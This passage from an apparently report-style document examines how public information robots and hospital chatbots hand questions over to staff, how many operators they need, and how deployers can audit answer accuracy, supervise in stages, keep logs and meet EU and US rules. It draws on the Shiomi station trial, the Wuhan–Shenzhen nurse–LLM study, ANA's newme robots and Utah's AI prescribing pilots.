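The researchers counted 85 situations in which the robot needed help. The software called the operator before the visitor left in 72 of them, or 84.7 per cent. It also made 23 unnecessary calls, mostly because of sensor noise and speech recognition errors. About a quarter of the calls were therefore false alarms, which is tolerable if the operator can dismiss one with a glance at the camera.

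Some of the 72 calls came too late to be much use.

| When the software called the operator | Situations (of 85) |
|---|---|
| Within 10 seconds | 32 |
| After 10 to 20 seconds | 29 |
| Later, but before the visitor left | 11 |
| Never | 13 |

In the 15.3 per cent of cases in the last row, the visitor had looked at the robot in silence for ten seconds after it spoke, or had asked for directions twice, but no operator came. If a busy hospital robot had 100 situations a day that called for an operator and missed the same share, about 15 patients a day would be left without help.

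The true share of missed problems was probably higher, because the researchers counted only problems that an observer could see. If the speech recogniser misidentified the destination, the robot gave directions to the wrong place without calling anyone. Shiomi and colleagues note that people who get an incorrect answer usually leave without complaining.

A large button marked "Talk to a person" would help most of the 13 visitors, since they could tell that the robot hadn't answered them. It wouldn't help someone who has received believable directions to the wrong platform. Catching that error requires checking the answer itself, for example by comparing the destination in the reply with the one on the visitor's ticket.

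### How many robots one operator can cover

The operator controlled the robot for 25 per cent of the trial (11,527 of 45,900 seconds). At that rate, an operator with four robots would have no spare time, and requests would often overlap.

If each of n robots needs help a fraction p of the time, independently of the others, the chance that two or more need it at once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n − 1)

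The second term is the chance that no robot needs help, and the third is the chance that exactly one does. For four robots and p = 0.25, this gives 1 − 0.316 − 0.422, or about 26 per cent.

The 26 per cent figure understates the problem for visitors. When one robot needs the operator, the chance that at least one of the other three also needs help is 1 − 0.75³, or 58 per cent. Delays also build up, because a robot still needs help while it waits for the operator. In a standard queueing model with one operator, random timings and visitors who never give up, two or more robots need help 52 per cent of the time, and the average wait is about as long as the average period of help. At the station, help lasted about two minutes on average, if the 95 calls account for all of the operator's time.

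The 25 per cent also includes long periods when nobody was talking to the robot. During conversations, the operator was in control 57 per cent of the time. The table uses the simple formula, which leaves out the effect of queues.

| Robots | Operators | Too few operators, quiet and busy periods together | Too few operators, when every robot has a visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6% | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 26% | 79% |
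| 4 | 2 | 5% | 43% |

Robots are short of help less often when operators share them. If two operators each looked after two robots, at least one pair would be short of help 12 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when both operators cover all four.

The assumption of independence fails during a major disruption, when operators are needed most. If fog cancels twenty flights, travellers will ask all four robots about rebooking within the same few minutes, and the robots may all need a person's help to answer. An airport should plan its operator numbers around its worst hour and have other staff who can join in.

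Newer robots should need much less help than Robovie, which correctly recognised only 21.3 per cent of what people said. If each of the four robots needed an operator 5 per cent of the time, two or more would need one at once only 1.4 per cent of the time. A hospital or airport can run a trial week with one operator per robot to measure what percentage of the time its robots need help, then decide how many robots each operator should cover.

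### Reception nurses and a language model

The best evidence on handover in hospitals comes from a trial that did not use a robot. *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) describes a study led by Erping Long and Yulan Nie. The researchers first recorded 35,418 conversations between patients and nurses at ten reception desks in Wuhan and Shenzhen. The average conversation lasted just over a minute. About 43 per cent concerned administration, 33 per cent the choice of department and 21 per cent basic medical questions. In 14 per cent of the conversations, people had to repeat a question or an answer.

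The team used the recordings to build a chatbot from GPT-3.5, partly by turning the nurses' answers into short facts about each site, such as which machine prints invoices. Without those facts, the chatbot's average accuracy score fell from 4.18 to 1.98 out of 5. When the team replaced them with an expert handbook, it scored 2.74. The nurses' everyday answers were evidently a better source than the handbook. Questions that a robot hands over could be equally useful, because staff can see from each one what the robot's data lacks.

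The chatbot resolved 68.0 per cent of queries within two rounds of question and answer, compared with 50.5 per cent for nurses. Part of this advantage may come from longer replies. When asked where to find gastroenterology, a nurse said only "Area B on the first floor", while the chatbot added good wishes and an offer of more help. Extra information can make a second question unnecessary, but a long spoken reply also delays the next person in the queue.

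For the randomised stage, the researchers assigned 2,185 patients at a Shenzhen hospital either to nurses alone or to the chatbot with nurses in support. Patients in the chatbot group spoke into a microphone, and a computer read out the replies. When the software flagged a reply as uncertain, a nurse reviewed and corrected it. The researchers had compiled a list of phrases that signal uncertainty, including "I'm not sure" and "I cannot furnish real-time data".

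| Result for the 2,164 patients analysed | Chatbot with nurses | Nurses alone |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.39 |
| Had to repeat a question or answer | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Negative emotion in the conversation | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.42 |
| Accuracy (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 4.23 |
| Safety (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.00 |

The chatbot with nurses was more pleasant and more thorough than nurses alone, but the differences in accuracy and safety were not statistically significant. Patients knew which group they were in, so novelty may have raised the satisfaction scores. The trial also excluded people over 60 and anyone who had difficulty communicating, who are among the patients most likely to need a person.

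The hospital's software missed six of the 40 replies that reviewers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful, according to *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of research on AI in nursing (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026). That is 15.0 per cent, almost the same as at the train station. The match is a coincidence, since the station's software looked for signs of trouble in the visitor's behaviour and the hospital's looked for them in the reply. With only 40 cases, the true share could be from about 6 to 30 per cent.

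False alarms were rare. The published rates imply about 36 alerts in 1,080 conversations, two of them unnecessary. Long told Yale Scientific's *Introducing Your New Receptionist* that the technology could handle 95 per cent of replies without help. But a model can be wrong without expressing any doubt. In one published example, a patient asked how to get to Building 1 while standing in it. The chatbot described a route along a corridor to the west, and its reply contained none of the listed phrases.

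The trial doesn't show whether the chatbot saved nurses any work. El Arab and colleagues note that the trial measured neither response times nor the nurses' total workload. The 20 nurses also switched between the two groups every four hours, and the analysis doesn't seem to have allowed for differences between nurses or shifts.

### Later trials

Later studies have tested other ways of dividing work between software and staff. El Arab and colleagues describe a voice system that made 1,606 calls to prepare patients for medical procedures. It gave approved instructions and passed certain concerns to nurses, and a registered nurse reviewed every call. This review can catch mistakes that the software doesn't flag, but it takes a nurse's time for each patient. The study had no group receiving usual care at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much work the system saved.

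*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients at two health centres. Some used a chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, some used it with staff support, and the rest didn't use it. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for those who used it alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't. But patients spent an average of 3.51 minutes with the chatbot, so total time may not have fallen.

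The two chatbot groups had similar results, which the researchers take as evidence that the chatbot can work without staff. El Arab and colleagues disagree, because finding no significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. An average also gives little information about the few patients who would have been stuck without help.

None of these trials used an information robot. The robot studies in the review by El Arab and colleagues did not involve nurses or patients, and the review found no study of what happens to people after an AI-related error. The station trial is therefore more relevant to a robot in a public hall than its age suggests.

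### ANA's newme robots

All Nippon Airways (ANA) has robots, called newme, that connect passengers to a person from the start, so no handover is needed. A member of staff at Kansai airport appears on the robot's screen. At a demonstration in Hiroshima, someone playing a passenger pressed a button to start the conversation, and the employee explained where to find the check-in machines and restaurants, according to Japan Today's *ANA launches inter-airport remote passenger support via telepresence robots*.

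The service began at Hiroshima on 21 August 2026. *ロボット「newme」を活用した空港間の遠隔サポートを開始* (2026), a Japanese announcement by the airline ANA and the robot's maker, avatarin, lists planned starts at Tsushima, Tottori, Nagasaki and Komatsu by 28 October. Each airport gets one or two robots, so the team at Kansai would cover between five and ten robots.

This design sends every question to a person, so the robot doesn't have to detect when to hand one over. The employee can hear hesitation, ask what the passenger means and admit to not knowing. But even simple questions take up an employee's time, and passengers have to wait if the whole team is busy. Staff at Kansai also need current local information, since they can't see whether a restaurant in Tsushima has closed early.

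In their English release, ANA and avatarin (2026) report a resolution rate of 98.4 per cent in tests at Haneda airport that covered more than 25,000 interactions. They don't explain what counted as resolved or who decided. If the rate applies to all the interactions, about 400 remained unresolved. The companies present the rate as equal to help in person but give no figure for a staffed desk.

An earlier trial in Tokyo gives a better idea of the workload. avatarin's *ローカル5Gとアバター技術を活用した「一拠点から複数箇所での遠隔区民サービス」実証* (2026) describes the use of newme robots from October to December 2025 in ward offices, which handle residents' paperwork. One operator covered two robots in the first phase, and two operators covered four in the second. They handled 1,470 cases with an average success rate of 96.9 per cent.

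Each operator handled 35.4 cases a day in the first phase and 25.7 in the second. Over an eight-hour day, 35 cases is about one every 14 minutes, so each operator could comfortably cover two robots. The reception nurses in Wuhan and Shenzhen had conversations of about a minute each, and a remote operator facing the same demand as those nurses could hardly cover one robot.

Five of the six ward employees surveyed rated the robots positively. Because the operators spoke to visitors first, employees knew what visitors needed before they reached the counter. Some visitors worried that others could overhear them, and some were startled when a robot with a remote operator spoke to them. Others suggested that AI should do the job. avatarin now plans to have AI take routine questions and operators take the harder ones, which would again require a reliable trigger for handing a question over.

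### Urgent cases and nights

A remote operator can't take a pulse or fetch a wheelchair, so in an emergency the robot should immediately alert the nearest staff. It should connect the operator at the same time, so that someone can talk to the patient until help arrives. The operator needs the robot's exact location and the emergency number for that site, which may differ from the number where the operator works.

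One example published with the nurse trial shows how much a good handover can add. A parent said that a wheezing child was suddenly having difficulty breathing. The nurse sent them straight to the emergency department and said she would tell its staff they were coming. The chatbot first directed them to paediatrics on the third floor and mentioned the emergency department only at the end of a long reply, which did not alert staff in either department.

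The triggers used at the train station would also be too slow for an emergency, since the software called the operator within ten seconds in only 32 of the 85 situations where the robot needed help. Words such as "can't breathe" should alert staff as soon as the speech recogniser transcribes them, before the language model has finished its reply. People who can't speak clearly still need a physical emergency button.

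At night, the software may send a request to an unstaffed desk, leaving the visitor waiting for someone who isn't coming. This is worse than the robot admitting that it can't answer. If nobody is on duty, the robot should say so immediately and offer a remote operator, a telephone number or the option to leave a message for the morning. A message is fine for a lost scarf but not for chest pain, so a hospital that leaves its robot on overnight needs someone who must answer urgent alerts.

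Remote teams suit quiet periods, because one team can cover several buildings where few people are asking questions. ANA and avatarin expect their service to shorten waits between flights, when regional airports have few staff on site. ANA is also considering letting operators work from home, according to Japan Today. This could make late shifts easier to fill, but passengers' personal details would appear on screens in private homes.

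### Languages that nobody on duty speaks

A robot that accepts fifty languages will eventually hand a question to a clerk who speaks one or two. If a traveller has explained in Vietnamese that her connecting flight is cancelled, the clerk needs a translated summary, and the robot should stay to interpret. It should also show her original words beside the translation so that a Vietnamese speaker can check the translation later.

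A central team can offer more languages than any single desk. ANA wants to make better use of employees who are experienced with international travellers, and one such employee at Kansai can help in Nagasaki and Komatsu on the same morning. In the Tokyo trial, operators helped people in English and Chinese at a small office without foreign-language staff. Those users rated the service 7.00 out of 7 on average, though avatarin doesn't say how many users there were.

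Machine translation is usually good enough for finding a gate or a lost bag. For symptoms or medicines, a hospital should connect a qualified interpreter by telephone or video. A mistranslated dose can harm a patient, and neither the patient nor the nurse could spot the error. Interpreters take time to reach, so the robot should request one as soon as it detects a health question in a language that nobody on duty speaks.

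### Desks that lost their staff

A handover also fails if the deployer has cut the staff who were supposed to receive it. The questions that a robot leaves to staff take longer to answer, so managers who reduce staff in proportion to the share of questions it answers may have too few people to handle the rest.

Suppose a desk with two clerks gets 60 questions an hour. Of these, 48 are easy and take half a minute each, and 12 are hard and take four minutes each, which makes 72 minutes of work. A robot that answers all the easy questions handles 80 per cent of the questions but saves the clerks only 24 minutes, a third of their work.

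If the deployer then removes one clerk, the other has 48 minutes of work in every hour. With random arrivals, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 8 to 16 minutes, depending on how much the hard questions vary in length. The average wait was under two minutes with two clerks and no robot, so the people with the hardest questions would be worse off.

Longer waits for staff would also lead the robot to answer when it is less sure, and so to give more wrong answers. A deployer can avoid this by keeping the desk fully staffed during the trial and measuring how many minutes of staff work the robot saves, rather than how many questions it answers.

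## Measuring accuracy and tracing a wrong answer

The share of questions a robot answers is a poor guide to both its accuracy and the work it saves. The same conversations can give a score of 92 or 45 per cent, depending on which ones the deployer counts.

### The Shenzhen robot's two scores

Ma and colleagues collected the Shenzhen guide robot's conversations over 20 days in November 2019. It gave an answer 12,543 times and only a stock reply, "I am still learning. Please ask the nursing staff," another 13,183 times. The researchers checked the answers by hand and found 92.32 per cent of them accurate. The manufacturer, which they don't name, had claimed near-perfect accuracy.

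| What the visitor got | Encounters | Share of answers | Share of all encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | about 11,580 | 92% | 45% |
| Wrong answer | about 963 | 8% | 4% |
| Stock reply | 13,183 | – | 51% |

The 92 per cent is the relevant figure for a patient who has just received an answer, while a hospital that wants to shorten the queue at its desk needs the 45 per cent. But a supplier can raise the first figure without correcting any mistakes, by making the robot refuse to answer more of the difficult questions.

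The two parts add up to 25,726 encounters, but the paper gives a total of 25,526. One figure probably contains a typo, which changes the shares by less than one percentage point.

A third denominator, the number of genuine questions, would be fairer than either, because some of the stock replies were reasonable. A stock reply fails a patient who asks for radiology in a language the robot doesn't know, but not the visitors who asked whether it had a girlfriend. Ma and colleagues list both kinds of question among those left unanswered but don't count them separately. If half the stock replies went to jokes and noise, the robot answered about 60 per cent of the genuine questions correctly.

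The published breakdown of questions by topic has a similar gap, because it covers only the questions that the robot answered. Besides medical information and directions, visitors asked about appointments and admission, hospital services, test results, payment and medicines. If the robot failed on most payment questions, payment would look like a rare concern, and a hospital that used the breakdown to plan improvements would overlook the problem.

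Even the 92 per cent figure may be too high, because the manual check was meant to ensure "a meaningful response" and the paper doesn't describe any comparison with the hospital's records. A checker who didn't know that a clinic had moved could have approved directions to its old floor. The paper also doesn't break down the wrong answers, about 48 a day, by type of question. The breakdown matters because 48 misread blood tests a day would be a reason to switch the robot off, while the same number of wrong directions to the toilets would only be a nuisance.

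### A relevant reply at Broca hospital

A language model can greatly reduce the number of stock replies a robot gives. In *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues compared two versions of a humanoid called ARI at Broca, a geriatric hospital in Paris, in 2023. Ten patients talked to a version with an older dialogue system, and 18 others to one with the language model Vicuna-13B. Each patient met the robot in a quiet room near the waiting area and could ask anything about its functions, such as helping them find their way around the hospital.

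| Share of exchanges | Older system (36 exchanges) | Language model (94 exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 25.0% | 74.5% |
| Free of errors | 27.8% | 70.2% |
| Robot failed to understand | 47.2% | 17.0% |
| Unrelated or unsuitable reply | 36.1% | 14.9% |
| Reply cut off before the end | 0% | 14.9% |
| Technical fault | 11.1% | 11.7% |

An exchange counted as a success if the reply was relevant, coherent and appropriate to the request. In one of the researchers' examples, a patient asks for the restroom and is told that it is on the right as he leaves the room. If it were on the left, the reply would still be relevant and coherent, and none of the four error categories covers a fluent reply that is false. The two researchers who coded the videos knew the hospital and may have noticed such mistakes, but the scheme didn't require them to check for these.

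This matters more for the second version than for the first, because the language model replaced many "I don't understand" replies, which can't send anyone the wrong way, with actual answers. The study can't show how many of those answers were correct.

The improvement in conversation is too large to dismiss, but its exact size is uncertain. The exchanges came from only 28 people, so they were not independent of each other, and the second version also had other upgrades. The researchers recruited 41 people but excluded 13, some because of technical malfunctions, and these exclusions probably made both versions look better. The language model is also long outdated. A current one would perform better, but the tests took place in a quiet room, so the results would still be a poor guide to how the robot would do in a busy lobby.

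### Ratings instead of facts

Most other studies measure what people thought of the robot. *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot* followed ARI through a further upgrade with 97 patients and relatives. The robot's usability score, which measures how easy people found it to use, rose from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100.

*A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head* (Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano, 2026) describes a trial of a robot head called Kim in three public places in Stuttgart, for several days each. Kim used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with retrieval from material about each place. On a scale from 0 to 10, visitors rated its usefulness 7.7 on average at the city library, 7.0 at the tourist information office and 5.5 at the building authority. These differences could be due to chance. Ten of the 49 people who filled in the questionnaire mentioned slow replies.

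The researchers didn't measure whether Kim's replies were correct. At the building authority, its material consisted of laws, and a wrong answer could cause someone's planning application to fail. Only seven people completed the questionnaire there, and the researchers think users at that site were more likely to work in the building than to have come with a planning question.

No study of a hospital or airport robot published in 2026 seems to have compared the robot's spoken replies with known correct answers. The study of the osteoarthritis robot in Enschede came close, because doctors approved the robot's answers in advance, but *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication* reports only how accurate people felt the robot was. In their June 2026 review of care robots, *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*, Qiu, Liu and Hao found that few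 studies systematically report how the robots fail. Satake and colleagues had coders check the facts in their shopping mall robot's replies, but a person did the listening for the robot.

Reports on chatbots show that better scoring isn't difficult. According to EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain*, a hospital chatbot that advises staff on antibiotics attempted 93 per cent of 200 simulated cases and got 87 per cent of the cases it attempted fully right. Readers can work out from these two figures that it was fully right in about 81 per cent of all cases.

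### Callers who know the answer

A deployer can measure accuracy by sending testers to question the robot, much as shops use mystery shoppers. Before each visit, someone writes down the correct answers from the official source, such as the airport's database or the clinic's schedule. For a question about a gate, the tester also needs the record as it stood when they asked the question.

The caller asks the questions aloud in the hall and writes down what they heard. This tests the microphone, the data, the language model and the loudspeaker together. Typing the same questions into the supplier's software would miss every error that noise causes.

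In *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public*, Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to visit a site at about the hour when the robot will work there. The checklist's 48 topics are grouped by subject (the robot, the people who meet it or the public site) and by stage (before, during or after the deployment). It draws on the team's own deployments and on interviews with six other researchers. One of the team used it for a robot in a university rotunda, but more people came than expected, so the robot moved more than it had in any test and a motor overheated.

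Liang and colleagues wrote the checklist for research teams, and it mainly covers practical matters such as power, permissions and staff training. An airport or hospital could use those parts almost unchanged, but it would have to add its own tests of whether the robot's answers are true.

Some test questions should have no ordinary answer. A caller can ask for a clinic that doesn't exist, a gate that the airline hasn't announced or another patient's appointment (using an invented patient). Another caller can describe chest pain, as long as the nurses know about the drill. The auditor marks each result as correct, wrong, a non-answer or a handover, and separately notes whether a handover was the right choice. Two people should mark the results independently, with a third to settle disagreements, as the Broca team did with its videos.

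Planned questions can't cover everything visitors ask, so the deployer should also mark a random sample of real conversations, including cases where the robot gave a stock reply or none. A language model can help sort these, but *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* notes that automated judges can have systematic biases and that expert review is still the standard they should be compared with. It makes sense for staff to mark everything the model flags and a random sample of what it passes.

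### Which mistakes count most

A single error rate counts every mistake equally, however serious. The table compares an invented airport robot before and after an update. It uses the earlier estimate that a traveller given the wrong gate loses 39 minutes on average, and the other losses are also illustrative.

| Type of question | Asked per day | Minutes lost per wrong answer | Wrong answers before the update | Wrong answers after |
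|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toilets and shops | 700 | 2 | 42 | 21 |
| Gates | 250 | 39 | 5 | 5 |
| Missed connections | 50 | 120 | 2 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | | 49 | 30 |

The update lowers the error rate from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent, but travellers now lose 717 minutes a day instead of 519 because the number of wrong answers about missed connections has doubled.

A random sample would probably not reveal this. Of 300 questions drawn from the robot's traffic, only about 15 would concern missed connections. Before the update, when 4 per cent of those answers were wrong, there was a 54 per cent chance that all 15 would be right. Testing 100 questions of each type is better. The auditor can then multiply each type's error rate by its share of the traffic and add the results to get the overall rate. To estimate the harm, the auditor can also weight each type by how serious a mistake would be.

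A hospital should still count missed emergencies separately.

### What 300 correct answers can prove

Suppose callers ask 300 questions and the robot gets every one right. If its true error rate is p, and the questions are independent, the chance of this is:

(1 − p)^300

A robot that gives one wrong answer in a hundred has a 4.9 per cent chance of answering all 300 questions correctly. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, 300 correct answers therefore show only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. If every answer is correct, dividing three by the number of checks gives the approximate limit for other sample sizes.

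The limit applies only to the mix of questions that the callers tested. If the 300 questions include 100 of each of three types, a perfect result still allows an error rate of about 3 per cent for any one type. Asking the same question 300 times proves very little about the answers to other questions.

In the earlier example of a traveller who would miss her flight, the robot had to be right 98.3 per cent of the time to justify answering. To show that it meets this standard, it would have to answer 179 gate questions with no mistakes, or 283 with one mistake. At four minutes a question, 283 questions would take one caller about 19 hours, which most airports could manage.

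A hospital would need far more tests for emergencies, about 3,000 without a miss, to show that a robot misses fewer than one in a thousand. Callers can't run that many, but an engineer can play 3,000 recorded phrases, with hall noise added, through the software overnight. The callers then only need to check that the alert reaches a nurse.

### Testing again after an update

A test result applies only to the version tested. The Shenzhen robot updated its own knowledge base from its conversations, so its November 2019 score may no longer have been accurate in December. When a supplier runs a language model in its own data centre, the deployer may not know that the model has changed.

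After the data changes, the deployer should test the questions whose answers should have changed and some whose answers should not. If a clinic moves, for example, the robot has to give the new floor for that clinic and the same floors as before for its neighbours. Ordinary code can do part of this testing every morning by comparing a few dozen answers with the source records.

A change of model can affect any answer, so it calls for the full set of questions. The most sensitive method is to give both versions the same questions. Suppose the old version gets 21 of 300 wrong and the new one 30. Judged by the totals alone, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). But if both versions get the same 20 questions wrong, they differ on only 11, of which the new version gets ten wrong and the old version one. If the versions were equally accurate, a split this uneven would occur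 only about once in 85 tests, so the deployer has good reason to keep the old version for now.

A question set becomes a less reliable test of accuracy once the supplier has seen it, because the supplier's engineers may fix the answers to those questions without fixing similar ones. The deployer should therefore keep some questions secret and replace others each time it runs the test.

### Utah's staged supervision

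Before a robot goes into service, its deployer can test it only on questions that someone thought of. Once it is in service, the deployer has to decide how closely to monitor it and when to reduce the monitoring. Utah has a working model in a different field. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state allowed an AI from the company Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of supervision. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

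The calculation used for the 300 questions applies here too. If the first 100 prescriptions are all sound, the true error rate could still be about 3 per cent, and after 500 sound prescriptions it could still be 0.6 per cent. A rate of 0.6 per cent is probably acceptable for treatments applied to the skin, but it would not be for heart medicines.

An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, but accounts differ on the stages of review. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then of a random sample of about 10 per cent.

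If 250 patients were spread over 192 drugs, each drug would get little more than one check on average, and some would get none. Counting by class ensures that every class gets a proper review. An information robot's replies need to be counted by topic in the same way, because checking 250 replies about toilets doesn't show whether its replies about appointments are accurate.

Doctors who check a 10 per cent sample are also slow to find rare errors. If one renewal in a hundred is wrong, doctors who sample 100 out of 1,000 have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no errors.

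In the first stage, a remote operator could approve each reply of a sensitive type before the robot speaks it. This adds several seconds, a delay that a patient asking about an appointment might accept but a traveller asking for the toilets would not. In the second stage, staff could read all such replies at the end of the day. In the third, they could read a weekly sample and every complaint. Directions to the toilets could start at the third stage.

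The deployer should consider the robot's error rate as well as its number of replies when deciding whether to loosen supervision. It should set a maximum error rate for each stage and return to closer supervision if the robot exceeds it or the supplier changes the model. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, has a related safeguard that requires written approval signed by all parties for any change to the company's methods and safety protocol. The agreement runs for 12 months, so the state has to look at the results before it extends the pilot.

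### What a log must hold

Audits give an error rate. When a visitor complains, the deployer has to find out what happened in one conversation, and the transcript alone rarely shows this.

Suppose a robot tells a traveller at 14:02 that her flight leaves from B15, but it leaves from B18. A full log shows that the airline moved the flight from B15 to B18 at 13:41 and that the robot's software had last read the live feed at 13:20. The language model correctly repeated an outdated record, so a better model would have made the same mistake. An investigator who had only the transcript and the final gate number might conclude that the model invented a gate. The airport needs to repair the feed and make the software check the age of its data.

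| What the log should hold | The fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The recording, or at least the transcript with the recogniser's confidence | The robot misheard the flight number |
| The request as the software understood it, and the query it sent | The software looked up the right flight on the wrong day |
| The record it received, and the time of the last successful reading of the feed | The data was false or outdated |
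| The model's name and version, its instructions and the retrieved passages | The model added or changed a detail |
| The exact words spoken, and any gesture or map | The robot said "left" and pointed right |
| Each request for staff, and who accepted it | A handover reached nobody |

The log has to store the flight record itself, because many databases overwrite old values. All the clocks must also agree. If the robot's clock is three minutes behind the airport's, nobody can tell whether an answer came just before or just after a gate change. A researcher interviewed by Liang and colleagues added matching clocks to the checklist after working with several sensors that needed matching time stamps.

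Several companies, such as the speech supplier, the model's provider and the airport, often hold different parts of the log. A shared number for each conversation lets an investigator put the parts together. Without it, someone has to match them by time, which is slow and unreliable when four robots are talking at once.

A log can also omit conversations in which the software failed. *Conversations with Andrea* (2025) analysed 4,524 logged requests to a humanoid robot in a museum. When an error interrupted the software, it logged neither the visitor's words nor the robot's. Any failure rate calculated from such a log will be too low. The remedy is to log each question before processing it and add the reply later, so that the question stays on record if the software crashes. Staff also have to check that the recording works. Liang and colleagues note that research teams commonly lose a session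 or two because of a flat battery or because someone forgot to start recording.

Repeating the question to the robot is a poor substitute for a log. The model may word its reply differently the second time, the data has probably changed, and the supplier may have replaced the model. Asking the model why it answered B15 is worse, because it will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it has any record of the conversation.

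Visitors can sometimes help trace a wrong answer. At Broca, one patient pointed to the transcript on the robot's screen and remarked that the robot had understood but wasn't answering the question, which ruled out the speech recogniser as the cause. Others blamed themselves and asked whether they were speaking loudly enough. People who think a failure is their own fault are unlikely to report it, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy.

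### From one complaint to the cause

An investigation should start by protecting the log from automatic deletion. The investigator then checks each step in processing the conversation, starting with the microphone, to find the first one whose output was wrong, because later steps often only pass the error on.

The next step is to find everyone else who received the same wrong answer. In the B15 example, the feed stopped at 13:20, and until someone restarted it, every reply about a gate that had changed since then was wrong. The log shows how many of these replies the robot gave. If the feed is still down, the airport can warn people with an announcement. The last step is to add the question to the test set, so that a later update can't bring the fault back unnoticed.

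Other deployers could also learn from the result, which is one reason Axelsson and colleagues argue for publishing accounts of failed interactions.

### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017 the robotics researcher Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which they called an ethical black box. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant parts of its internal state. They argued that without such a record, investigators can't establish how a robot caused an accident or who is responsible. Winfield and others later drafted an open standard for ethical black boxes in social robots.

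The proposal suits information robots well, but with two changes. It focuses on the robot's own sensors and decisions, while a wrong gate number often comes from a database in another building, so the recorder would also have to record the data and text that other companies' systems send to the robot.

A robot's recorder would also need to keep its data for longer than an aircraft's. An aircraft's recorder typically keeps the last 25 hours and overwrites anything older, which is enough because people notice a crash immediately. A patient may not discover until weeks later that a robot gave him the wrong advice about fasting, and by then such a recorder would have erased the conversation.

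### Keeping the log and deleting the recording

A deployer can trace more wrong answers if it keeps records of conversations for longer. But the GDPR limits how long it may keep them, and a hospital robot's records may include a recording of a patient mentioning a diagnosis. The records may also be used as evidence in court, which gives some deployers a reason to keep more of them and others to keep fewer.

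Much of the conflict disappears if the deployer sets a separate period for each kind of data. The periods here are only a suggestion:

- Recordings of voices: a day or two, long enough for staff to check a random sample against the transcripts
- Transcripts, with names and dates of birth removed: about three months
- Technical data such as flight numbers, feed times and model versions: a year or more
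- Everything about a conversation under investigation: until the case closes

Because recordings are deleted early, the deployer can't later check whether a traveller whose transcript reads "B50" actually said "B15". The random check gives the deployer an error rate for speech recognition, but it can't settle an individual complaint that arrives after a week.

Removing names from a transcript does not always hide who was speaking. Many people in a small town would recognize the person who said, "I'm the bus driver who had the kidney transplant in May." Hospital transcripts therefore need restricted access as well. In Utah, Nolla may give outside auditors data about individual patients for validation only after removing identifying details, and the state must vet the auditors.

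A robot that clears each conversation when the visitor leaves can still keep a log if it writes the log to separate storage that it cannot read. *A GPT-reinforced social robot for patient communication* warns that many language model services also log conversations. Even after a hospital deletes its own copy, another may remain in a data centre abroad.

To trace a complaint, staff need to find the right conversation among thousands, preferably without the hospital storing the visitor's name or face. A short code for each conversation, shown on the robot's screen or printed on a slip, would make this possible. The visitor could quote the code when complaining or when asking for the conversation to be deleted.

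## Rules and standards that apply before a robot is put to use

An airport in Europe or the United States can start using an information robot without testing any of its answers, because few of the rules that apply beforehand require the answers to be true. Most require only that the robot is safe, that people know they are talking to AI, or that disabled visitors can use it.

| Rule | What it requires | Must the answers be true? |
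|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People know they are dealing with AI | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk management, logs, human oversight and "appropriate" accuracy | Partly, but the Act sets no minimum score |
| Medical-device law | Evidence that the device is safe and works, in more detail for riskier devices | Largely, for its medical purpose |
| California's AB 3030 and AB 489 | A notice on clinical messages written by AI, and no false suggestion of a medical licence | Only about who is giving the advice |
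| Accessibility law | Disabled visitors can get the information too | No |
| Robot safety standards | Protection from injury | No |

A US rule on flight delays comes closer to regulating a robot's answers. Airlines must update the flight displays and other information sources they control at American airports within 30 minutes of learning of a cancellation, a diversion or a delay of at least half an hour. An airline's robot seems to be such a source. However, the rule doesn't cover gate changes, and a robot that belongs to the airport is outside the airline's control.

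### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a system that talks to people to make sure they know it is AI by the time they first interact with it. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it to use under its own name, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The provider is usually the supplier, but an airport that commissions a robot and puts its own brand on it may become the provider. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

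The European Commission (2026) explains the Article 50 disclosure duty in guidelines whose text it approved in July 2026 and formally adopted later. The duty is meant to help people decide how far to rely on what a system tells them. A robot that identifies itself as AI complies with Article 50 even if it then sends a traveller to the wrong gate.

The guidelines cover humanoid robots but exclude route planners that answer a single request and search tools that return existing information unchanged. A robot that discusses the way to gate B18 with a traveller therefore needs a notice, while a touch-screen map showing the same route does not.

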